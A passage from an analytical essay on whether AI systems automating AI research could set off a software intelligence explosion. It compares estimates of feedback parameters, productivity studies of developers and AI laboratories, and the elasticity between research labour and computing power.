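In this model, the cap on θ applies only in the long run. While people are the bottleneck, research labour follows the ceiling, which rises 3.2 times as fast as inference efficiency in the central calibration, so θ is about 3.2. As AI labour becomes the bottleneck, θ falls towards 1.

The phase could last through most of the automation of AI research. If AI labour is a thousand times human labour and σ is 0.61, AI labour becomes the tighter limit only once AI systems can do about 93% of the work. Progress could therefore speed up for a long time, even with an efficiency return below 1, and then start to fade. Even an accurate value of θ measured during partial automation would be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

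### An exponent from cost, speed and quality

Other researchers think θ could stay above 1 after AI systems have taken over the research, because better software also makes each system better at research. To test this, they estimate how much extra labour a given improvement in training efficiency provides.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, works through this in *Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production*. Better software can reduce the cost of running a system, make it faster, or improve the quality of its work. He leaves quality aside at first and combines the other two:

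gain in research labour = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed gain)^0.3

The exponent of 0.7 reflects diminishing returns from adding workers in parallel. Running each copy faster avoids these diminishing returns, but faster copies use more computing per second, so fewer fit on the chips. Research output therefore grows with speed to the power of 0.3.

Greenblatt guesses that doubling training efficiency is about as hard as cutting the cost of running an existing system by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Cheaper systems tend to have fewer layers to compute in sequence, so he sets the speed gain at the cube root of the cost reduction. The gain in labour is then (cost reduction)^0.8. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, labour grows in exact proportion to training efficiency. He calls the exact match a coincidence but thinks the exponent relating the two is close to 1.

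Greenblatt's exponent of 1 differs from θ because he measures labour by how much faster the existing staff would have to work. On that measure, doubling the number of workers multiplies labour by only 2^0.7. When labour is measured in equivalent researchers, his exponent corresponds to a θ of 1/0.7, or 1.43.

Greenblatt's guess about cost matters most. He considers exponents from 0.5 to 2 plausible instead of 1.25, which gives a θ from 0.57 to 2.29. An exponent of 0.5 matches the rule of thumb that cutting training compute fourfold only halves the cost of running a model. He suggests that the option of improving quality, together with improvements made purely for speed, might raise his exponent only from 1 to about 1.1.

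### Adjusting for smarter AI and fixed hardware

Davidson thinks Greenblatt's allowance for quality is much too small. In an online exchange about whether software alone could drive an explosion, he argued that doubling the software level yields about two doublings of parallel research labour (a θ of 2), because more training makes each system more productive and better algorithms also make it cheaper to run.

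Greenblatt estimated that language-model software improves 3- to 4-fold a year, while hardware grows 4-fold and the workforce doubles. He counted the doubled workforce as a 1.6-fold increase in labour after applying a penalty for working in parallel. He gave labour a weight of 0.6 and computing 0.4, because he guessed that researchers would be about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the computing.

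He acknowledged an error in his original calculation. In the corrected version, research effort grows by 0.4·ln 4 + 0.6·ln 1.6 = 0.84 log points a year. Software growth of 3.5-fold, or 1.25 log points, gives a return of 1.50 when labour and computing grow together. With hardware fixed, only labour's 60% counts, so the return falls to 0.90. That figure uses Greenblatt's speed-based measure of labour. If labour is instead counted in equivalent researchers, r is 0.63.

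| Assumption about better software | θ | θ·r with hardware fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and faster, cost exponent 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Cheaper and faster, cost exponent 1.25 | 1.43 | 0.90 |
| Cheaper and faster, cost exponent 2 | 2.29 | 1.44 |
| Davidson's two doublings of labour | 2 | 1.26 |

With Davidson's value, growth accelerates instead of slowly fading. Greenblatt largely accepted the argument and raised his probability that a software-only explosion is feasible from about 50% to about 60%. He remained more pessimistic than one might expect from a θ of 2, partly because he expects returns to fall as software approaches its limits.

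Davidson bases his θ of 2 on two kinds of evidence, neither of which comes from AI systems doing AI research. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. He gives more weight to the experiments and settles on 2, the same factor that Forethought uses in its estimate of r. Using the experiments' 1.7 instead would lower Forethought's final value from 1.2 to about 1.0, almost exactly the threshold, and using the productivity studies' 2.5 would raise it to 1.5.

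*Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production* quotes an older set of Davidson's estimates that shows a similar gap. Considering efficiency alone, he estimated returns of about 1, 1.5 and 1.6. Including capability, he guessed about 3, but thought values from 0.5 to 6 were plausible. The increase from the efficiency-only figures to 3 corresponds to a θ of roughly 2 to 3.

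### Research judgement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats better judgement as the main driver of faster research. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls this judgement "research taste" and defines it as skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste can speed up research on fixed hardware because each experiment is more informative. Faster coding helps less and less as projects run short of computing power for experiments.

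In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. Doubling taste therefore doubles progress, with no penalty for duplicated work. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when the software level doubles. If nothing else changes, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates when m exceeds β. This is the usual condition with m in place of λθ. The forecasters call the result a "taste-only singularity".

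They assume that the best human researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, which is 1.9 doublings of taste. To meet the condition, AI taste would have to rise from the median to that level within about 2.6 doublings of the software level if β is 0.72, or within about 6.5 if β is 0.29.

Nobody has measured how quickly AI judgement improves, though this parameter has the largest effect on how long the model takes to get from automated coding to superintelligence. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, a taste-only singularity occurs in 38% of simulations. Like Tadepalli's 49%, this figure depends on the chosen distributions. The forecasters say that some of their parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses.

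The model also extrapolates far beyond human experience. It assumes that each standard deviation of ability multiplies the value of an experiment by the same amount, about 1.5. A survey with 12 responses roughly supports this within the human range. But the assumption also implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would get almost 50 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and there is no evidence for or against that. Good judgement comes partly from seeing how experiments turn out, so it may improve slowly if the number of experiments can't grow.

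Part of the model depends on time horizons, for which the evidence is no stronger. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one assumption, whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. It argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle this, and that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work would be more precise. The same doubt applies to the automation return, since Tadepalli assumes the horizon keeps growing in step with software. METR's simpler model does not separate judgement from engineering, so it is of little use for predicting what happens once AI systems do all the research.

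### Where the disagreement lies

With A measured as inference efficiency, Tadepalli's model caps θ at 1 in the long run, whereas Davidson and the AI Futures Project allow higher values. The difference is partly one of definition. Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task, so an AI system that does a task brilliantly counts as several that do it adequately, and better judgement counts, in principle, as greater efficiency.

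But he estimates efficiency mainly from the price of reaching a fixed test score, and that price doesn't reflect improvements beyond the score. He acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

Let q be the size of the omission, so that each 1% gain in measured inference efficiency comes with a further q% of useful research from better work on tasks that AI systems already do. Then θ for AI labour is 1 + q, and the efficiency return becomes (1 + q)·r. If r is 0.80, as it is when computing counts as research effort, a q of 0.25 raises the return to the threshold of 1. Davidson's θ of 2 doesn't mean that q is 1, because he started from training efficiency.

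Any estimate of q also has to subtract the extra cost of running better systems. The cost of running the best available model has risen several-fold a year, so a company with fixed chips could run fewer copies of it. If a new system does three times as much useful research as the old one but costs three times as much to run, the company gains only from less duplicated work.

If q is large, tasks that only people can do become more important. With q at 1, the efficiency return would rise from 1.07 to 2.14, slightly above the median automation return of 2.01 in Tadepalli's draws. Better judgement on automated tasks would then help little unless AI systems also took over the remaining tasks quickly. In his model, people always do some of the work, and he considers it unsuited to full automation. If AI systems could do every research task, the automation condition would no longer apply, and θ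 would be 1 + q.

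## What do measurements of programmers and AI laboratories show so far?

Most estimates of θ rest on guesses about AI systems that don't exist yet. But programmers and AI researchers already use AI every day, so in principle we could measure how much extra research today's systems provide and how fast that amount grows as software improves. Most studies instead measure something easier, such as how much code people write, how long they take to finish a task, or how many products they release. Only research progress enters the growth equation, and a large gain in code can produce a much smaller gain in research.

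### Time to finish a task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known randomised trial, which is now more than a year old. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

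The developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces could not make AI look better. The trial therefore gives a good baseline for early 2025, when the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It is weak evidence about the agents that programmers use now, which can work on their own for hours.

METR, which ran the trial, began a larger one in August 2025 with newer tools. According to METR (2026), it included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (1.22 times as fast) and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero change.

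METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

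A trial can greatly underestimate how much AI speeds up work if developers withhold even a few of the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose AI cuts the time for 90 hours of submitted work by 4%, and cuts another 10 hours of withheld work to one hour. The true gain in speed is then 14%, but the trial would measure only 4%. One reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), deliberately chose values that favour high speedups and arrived at about 20%. The paper does not present this as a best guess, but the result suggests that METR's data would be consistent with a doubling of speed only if selection were much stronger than the reanalysis assumed.

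### From code to finished products

Company records avoid the problem of reluctant volunteers, but they measure output rather than the time taken to finish fixed tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for the shared code, and it is merged when the project accepts it.

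He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To remove company-wide trends, they used developers whose AI use did not change as a comparison group. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with experience. The company as a whole came close to doubling its output only in the tenth month after the announcement. Under strict controls for the calendar month, the gain was 1.5-fold at the observed usage and reached 2-fold only after about nine months of use. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the average pull request became larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

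This is among the largest gains any field study has reported, and He and colleagues suggest treating it as an upper bound. The company placed no limit on AI spending and encouraged people to experiment. The gains were mostly in newer parts of the code, with very little in the oldest, which fits the slowdown METR measured on mature projects. The developers also chose when and how much to use AI. A developer with a lot to build in a given month might use more AI and submit more pull requests, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

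The extra output also roughly doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer had to handle, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat at this company, but broader data look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request rose several times faster.

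Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang looked beyond coding to the software that reaches users. MIT Sloan's account of their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), reports that coding activity rose by up to 180% but releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If both figures describe the same developers, releases rose by about a quarter of a percent for each 1% increase in coding.

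### What AI laboratories report about themselves

Figures from AI companies are closer to AI research, but the companies collect them from their own staff and often use their own models as judges. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the most detail. Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, but this is weak evidence of faster work, because a company whose AI wrote all its code could be as slow as before if its engineers spent all the time they saved on checking that code. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

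In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

A survey by METR (2026) suggests one reason why. METR asked 349 technical workers separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median worker reported being 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. People do more of the tasks that AI makes quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that they would otherwise have skipped. If the same gap applied at Anthropic, the fourfold gain would shrink to between 1.9-fold and 2.7-fold. Anthropic tried to avoid this gap by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway, but METR suspects that respondents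 did not read the question that way.

METR's survey has weaknesses of its own. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how far developers overestimated their gains in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, so other respondents may have overestimated theirs.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make the code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by as much. The test also supplies the goal and an automatic score, which researchers usually have to work out for themselves.

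Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, asking the models what they would have done next. A Claude model that knew how each session had ended judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If these cases are typical, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would match researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were poor.

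In one experiment, AI agents came closer to doing a whole research project. They tried to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and recovered 97% of the performance that poor supervision would normally lose. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

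Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. According to the company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The index does not measure how much faster the work gets done.

OpenAI's figures are also mixed. In July 2026, the company said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research, but it measures an input to research rather than the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's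 agents completed successfully. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), considers OpenAI's results on real research tasks flat.

### Why large coding gains shrink

Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 hours of other work and 8 hours of coding. The researcher finishes in 68 hours instead of 100, and is therefore 1.47 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only 1.67 times as fast. In general, if a share s of the work becomes m times as fast, the overall speed rises by a factor of

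1/(1 − s + s/m)

This formula, known as Amdahl's law, would also explain the gap between coding and releases. Making coding 2.8 times as fast makes releases 1.3 times as fast if coding is about 36% of the work behind a release. Other explanations are possible, such as developers starting more projects that they never finish.

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but researchers can switch to methods that use more code and less of everything else. The benefit depends on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, σ. With no substitution (σ = 0), the gain is 1.47-fold. It rises to 1.65-fold if σ is 0.5 and to 1.90-fold if σ is 1, which is still far below 5-fold.

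Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue. Bottlenecks can also arise within AI software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where running a system requires two processes and AI is good at improving only one of them. If each accounts for half of the computation, a 52-fold efficiency gain in one makes the whole system only 1.96 times as efficient, and further gains in that process add almost nothing. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Some components also have hard limits; for example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

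### How to get from uplift to θ

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of a research staff. If the staff stays the same size, effective research labour E grows in proportion to uplift, so

θ = (change in the log of uplift)/(change in the log of A)

In a hypothetical laboratory, uplift rises from 10% to 30% while software (A) improves threefold. The log of the uplift multiplier increases by ln(1.3/1.1) = 0.167 and the log of A by ln 3 = 1.10, so θ = 0.167/1.10 = 0.15. If r is 1.2, θ·r is 0.18, below the threshold of 1.

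This calculation requires uplift at two dates, but most studies measure it only once. METR's survey is an exception because respondents also estimated what their uplift had been a year earlier. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, an increase of 0.43 log points. If software improved by 1.27 log points over the same period, as in the time-horizon estimate, θ would be 0.34.

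Developers also trained their models with more computing power, which had been growing by roughly 1.5 log points a year. If a 1% gain in training efficiency improves a model as much as 1% more training computing power, the two together grew by 2.77 log points. Each 1% improvement in software then adds only 0.43/2.77 = 0.16% to research labour. With r at 1.2, θ·r is 0.19, close to the figure for the hypothetical laboratory. The θ of 0.15 in that example is too high if the laboratory's training computing power grew as well.

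Uplift also rises with experience, as it did for the developers in the study by He and colleagues, and with spending on running AI systems. Ignoring either makes the estimate of θ too high. Overestimating uplift at the earlier date makes it too low. If AI slowed people down in March 2025 by as much as in METR's trial, the increase to a twofold uplift would be 0.87 log points, and θ would be 0.31 instead of 0.16.

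Units are another problem, because θ requires labour to be measured in equivalent researchers. METR's survey came close to this by asking respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. It also asked how long they would have taken to do equally valuable work alone. If people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, the number of copies should be larger than the gain in speed. METR did not clearly find this in the answers, so respondents may not have distinguished between the two questions.

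### A chain of three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues separate the feedback loop into steps that researchers could measure one at a time. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r · ε_RC · ε_CA > 1

In this model, ε_CA is the elasticity of AI capabilities with respect to the software level, and ε_RC is the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capabilities. Their product is θ. Research effort combines people, computing for experiments, and computing for running AI researchers.

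To quantify the condition, they measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which comes from the *Rosetta Stone* study, and count one ECI point as one log unit of capability. They take r to be 1 because software and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They set ε_CA to 6.5 because a one-log-point increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that better software has the same effect.

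There is almost no evidence on ε_RC, but the loop can sustain itself only if ε_RC is at least about 0.15 (1 divided by 6.5). This means that each additional ECI point would have to increase research effort by at least about 15%, because gaining a point takes about 15% better software, which takes about 15% more cumulative research when r is 1. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

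For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. There was no conclusive evidence of uplift at the start of this period, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point. In the notation used here, θ is 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, and θ·r is also 0.56. They conclude that feedback is probably not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it is getting stronger.

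The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | θ | r | θ·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| True uplift is 2-fold, not 4-fold | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Human work accounts for only a third of research effort | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Software improves 2.5-fold a year | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Software improves 3.5-fold a year | 0.56 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| Software improves 10-fold a year | 0.56 | 2.10 | 1.18 |

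Cunningham and colleagues expect the fourfold uplift to be an overestimate. They also note that uplift on human work raises total research output by less, because human work is only one input. Both corrections lower θ, and together they would bring it down to 0.09.

Only the tenfold rate of software progress, a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers every stage of training, puts the loop above the threshold. But this rate is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. At 6.5 points per log point, a 16-point gain corresponds to 2.5 log points of better software and more training computing combined. More than a year passed between the two models, so tenfold annual progress would account for at least nearly all of the gain. That would leave almost no room for growth in training computing, which has historically increased 4- to 5-fold a year. It seems more likely that software has improved more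 slowly, or that the figure of 6.5 points is too high for recent models. A lower figure would reduce θ.

The comparison also mixes two models, because Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold uplift while using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.8, the return per ECI point was below 9%. Two of the researchers, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from capabilities to algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

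Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate ε_RC from budgets, which does not depend on asking people how productive they are. A company can get more AI labour by running more copies or by using a more capable model. If AI labour is proportional to K · C^γ, where K is the computing that runs AI researchers and C is capability, then

ε_RC = γ · S_K

S_K is the share of the research budget that goes into running AI researchers. The formula assumes companies divide their budgets efficiently, so that an input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes. An older study of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute implies γ is between 0.15 and 0.3.

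No AI company publishes S_K. If it were 10%, θ would be between 0.10 and 0.20, well below the 0.56 from staff surveys but similar to the estimate from METR's survey. Reaching the threshold at r = 1 would require an S_K of at least 51% if γ is 0.3, and more than 100% if γ is 0.15. But the formula leaves out reductions in the cost of running a given model, so it probably understates the effect of better software.

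### Why θ could rise

The loop could strengthen even if θ is low today, because AI still supplies only part of the research labour. If total research labour is the sum of human and AI labour, and AI labour grows in proportion to the software level A, then a 1% improvement in software adds 1% to AI labour but less than 1% to the total. θ then equals AI's share of the total.

The hypothetical laboratory fits this pattern exactly, because AI labour tripled from 10% to 30% of human labour while software tripled. The next table continues the example with r = 1.2.

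| Software level | Uplift before and after | Average θ | θ·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tripling | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Second tripling | 1.3 to 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Third tripling | 1.9 to 3.7 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Fourth tripling | 3.7 to 9.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Fifth tripling | 9.1 to 25.3 | 0.93 | 1.12 |

The technology stays the same from the first row to the last. The loop crosses the threshold when AI supplies five sixths of all research labour, which corresponds to an uplift of 6. If r were 1 or less, the loop would never cross it. The example optimistically assumes that AI can replace people at any task. Work that only people can do would eventually limit the gains.

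The budget formula leads to the same conclusion, since θ rises in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to AI labour. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in computing for internal coding models suggests that this share is growing quickly, although it may have started from almost nothing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that automating research can offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Part of the effect in its model comes from higher output funding more research, which a software-only loop does not include.

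Less direct evidence suggests that θ is already rising. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Anthropic's figures have also risen sharply in recent times, though most of them measure code or the share of work that Claude does. But respondents to METR's survey predict that AI will multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, up from 2 a year earlier. That is a gain of 0.22 log points, compared with 0.43 the year before. If they are right and software keeps improving at the same rate, θ would halve. People are often bad at forecasting their own productivity, and these respondents may have added a similar amount each year (0.7, then 0.5) without thinking in percentages.

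Averages over a long period also understate the current θ if it has risen recently. If AI labour adds to human labour and uplift is fourfold, AI supplies three quarters of the total and θ is now 0.75, compared with the average of 0.56 since early 2025. With a twofold uplift, θ would be 0.5.

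## Does a fixed supply of computing power reduce the returns?

AI researchers can rarely work out in advance whether a new idea will improve a neural network, so they train models to find out, which takes chips. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour multiplies while the number of chips stays the same. Careful planning could get more out of each experiment, but perhaps only up to a point. Beyond that point, progress would slow because later ideas take more experiments to find.

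Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI laboratories are already short of computing power for experiments. If they are, an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's adds nothing, so it isn't worth running any copies. This argument treats researchers only as a source of ideas, but they also write code, stop failing experiments early and find ways to test the same idea with fewer chips. How far this work can make up for a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power.

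### A ceiling on the speed of research

This σ is separate from the one between research tasks. Tadepalli's model covers only the latter, although Tadepalli notes that computing for experiments could be a strong complement to labour. To include experiments, let E be research labour and K the computing available for experiments, both measured so that today's level is 1. The standard formula with a constant σ combines them into a total research input F:

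F = [w · K^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1−w) · E^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

The weight w is computing's share of the contribution to research today. F then takes the place of E in the growth equation:

growth rate of A = c · F^λ · A^(−β)

When σ is below 1, the exponents on K and E are negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as E grows. With K fixed at 1, F cannot exceed (1/w)^(σ/(1−σ)). The next table gives F for equal weights, and the speed of research relative to today if λ is 1 and we ignore rising difficulty.

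| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 (10/11) | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

A modest change in σ therefore raises the ceiling from 2 to 32 or 1,024. The ceiling of 32 falls to 8 if λ is 0.6 instead of 1, and to 7.6 if λ stays at 1 but computing's weight is two thirds, as OpenAI's budget suggests.

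Acceleration ends well before research reaches the ceiling. Let s be the percentage rise in F that follows a 1% rise in labour. With fixed chips, growth accelerates only while s·θ·r is above 1, where r is the return to labour and computing growing together. At σ = 0.83 with equal weights, s is 0.50 today, 0.39 with ten times the labour and 0.20 with a thousand times. If a company replaces its researchers with a thousand times as much AI labour, research immediately becomes about ten times as fast, but it keeps accelerating only if θ·r is above 5. OpenAI's staff and computing imply an r between 0.86 and 1.54.

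Whitfill and Wu derive the long-run conditions for accelerating growth when θ equals 1. If σ is above 1, labour can fully make up for missing chips, and the condition is the usual r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1−w)·r > 1, so r would have to exceed 3 if computing's weight, w, were two thirds. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate forever only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a human research staff of constant size could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

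### Estimating σ from what laboratories buy

Whitfill and Wu made what they call a first empirical estimate of this σ at leading AI companies. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year.

Their method assumes that companies do a given amount of research as cheaply as they can. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys more computing per researcher, and the size of this shift reveals σ:

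ln(computing per employee) = σ · ln(wage/price of computing) + constant

If the relative price of computing halves and companies then use four times as much per employee, σ is 2. If they use only 41% more, σ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu let the constant differ between companies so that permanent differences in productivity don't affect the result.

The data involve a lot of guesswork. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and mostly from job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. Whitfill and Wu priced computing at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They had no direct figures on computing for experiments, so they assumed it was a third of each company's estimated training computing, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

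They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, when total research computing is the input. At that value, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so a fixed supply of chips would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

Their second version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. It replaces research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research computing divided by training computing. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, a value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

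When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data, the standard errors rise to 0.66 and 0.42. The 95% interval for σ would still be entirely above 1 in the first version and entirely below 1 in the second.

### Why the definition reverses the result

Both versions describe the same budgets. Suppose computing power becomes half as expensive relative to wages, companies use four times as much of it per employee, and the largest training runs become eight times as big. An experiment that is a fixed fraction of their size then needs eight times as much computing power, so it costs four times as much relative to wages.

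| Change over the period | Total computing | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | halves | rises 4-fold |
| Quantity per employee | rises 4-fold | halves |
| Spending relative to wages | doubles | doubles |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

Computing takes a growing share of the budget in both columns. If computing got cheaper, companies must have been shifting towards it, as they would if the inputs were substitutes. If experiments instead got more expensive, companies kept paying for them, as they would if the inputs were complements.

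Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions, but one of their tests counts against the first. If total computing were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should leave the estimate unchanged. Instead, the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10.

The second version has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu set research computing at a third of training computing, so by assumption every company has the same number of frontier experiments in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. In effect, the regression measures how headcount moved with prices and the size of training runs, and contains no information about companies trading experiments against staff. Training computing also appears on both sides of the equation, so it is not reassuring that the regression explains 98% of the variation in computing per employee.

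The estimate based on total computing is also less stable than its standard error suggests. It is 2.30 for DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, but 1.49 for 2020 onwards. The latter has a standard error of 0.67, so σ could well be 1 or less. Calculating computing prices differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where the ceiling applies.

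A general rise in researchers' productivity might increase both wages and the use of computing. To reduce this problem, they also made estimates using only the variation in wages that local pay levels predict. The results were 2.77 for total computing and 0.13 for frontier experiments, close to the original ones.

The sample covers four companies during a decade in which chips got cheaper, models got larger and staff numbers grew together. The 27 observations therefore contain much less information than 27 independent ones would, and standard errors that account for this are unreliable with only four companies. Companies may also have bought chips to serve customers or secure future supply, rather than to minimise the cost of that year's research. Most importantly, computing grew faster than staff in the data. In a software intelligence explosion, labour would grow perhaps a thousandfold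 while computing stayed fixed, and nothing in the sample resembles that. The study gives good reason to measure frontier experiments directly, but σ remains almost as uncertain as before.

### Do estimates from other industries apply?

Researchers at Epoch AI had made the sceptical case before this study. They had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at estimates from other parts of the economy. One well-known study puts σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. At that value, they argued, a software-only explosion would end after "less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

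Davidson quotes and answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where he says he isn't sure how they reached this figure. One way to get it is from the condition s·θ·r > 1. At σ = 0.7 with equal weights, s falls from 0.5 to 0.27 once labour has grown tenfold. By then, acceleration has ended if θ·r is below about 3.7.

Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide. The estimates of σ he knows of for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, but they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, σ seems closer to 1. Jones has suggested this is because firms eventually find production methods that suit whichever input is abundant. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise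 their work in this way within days or weeks.

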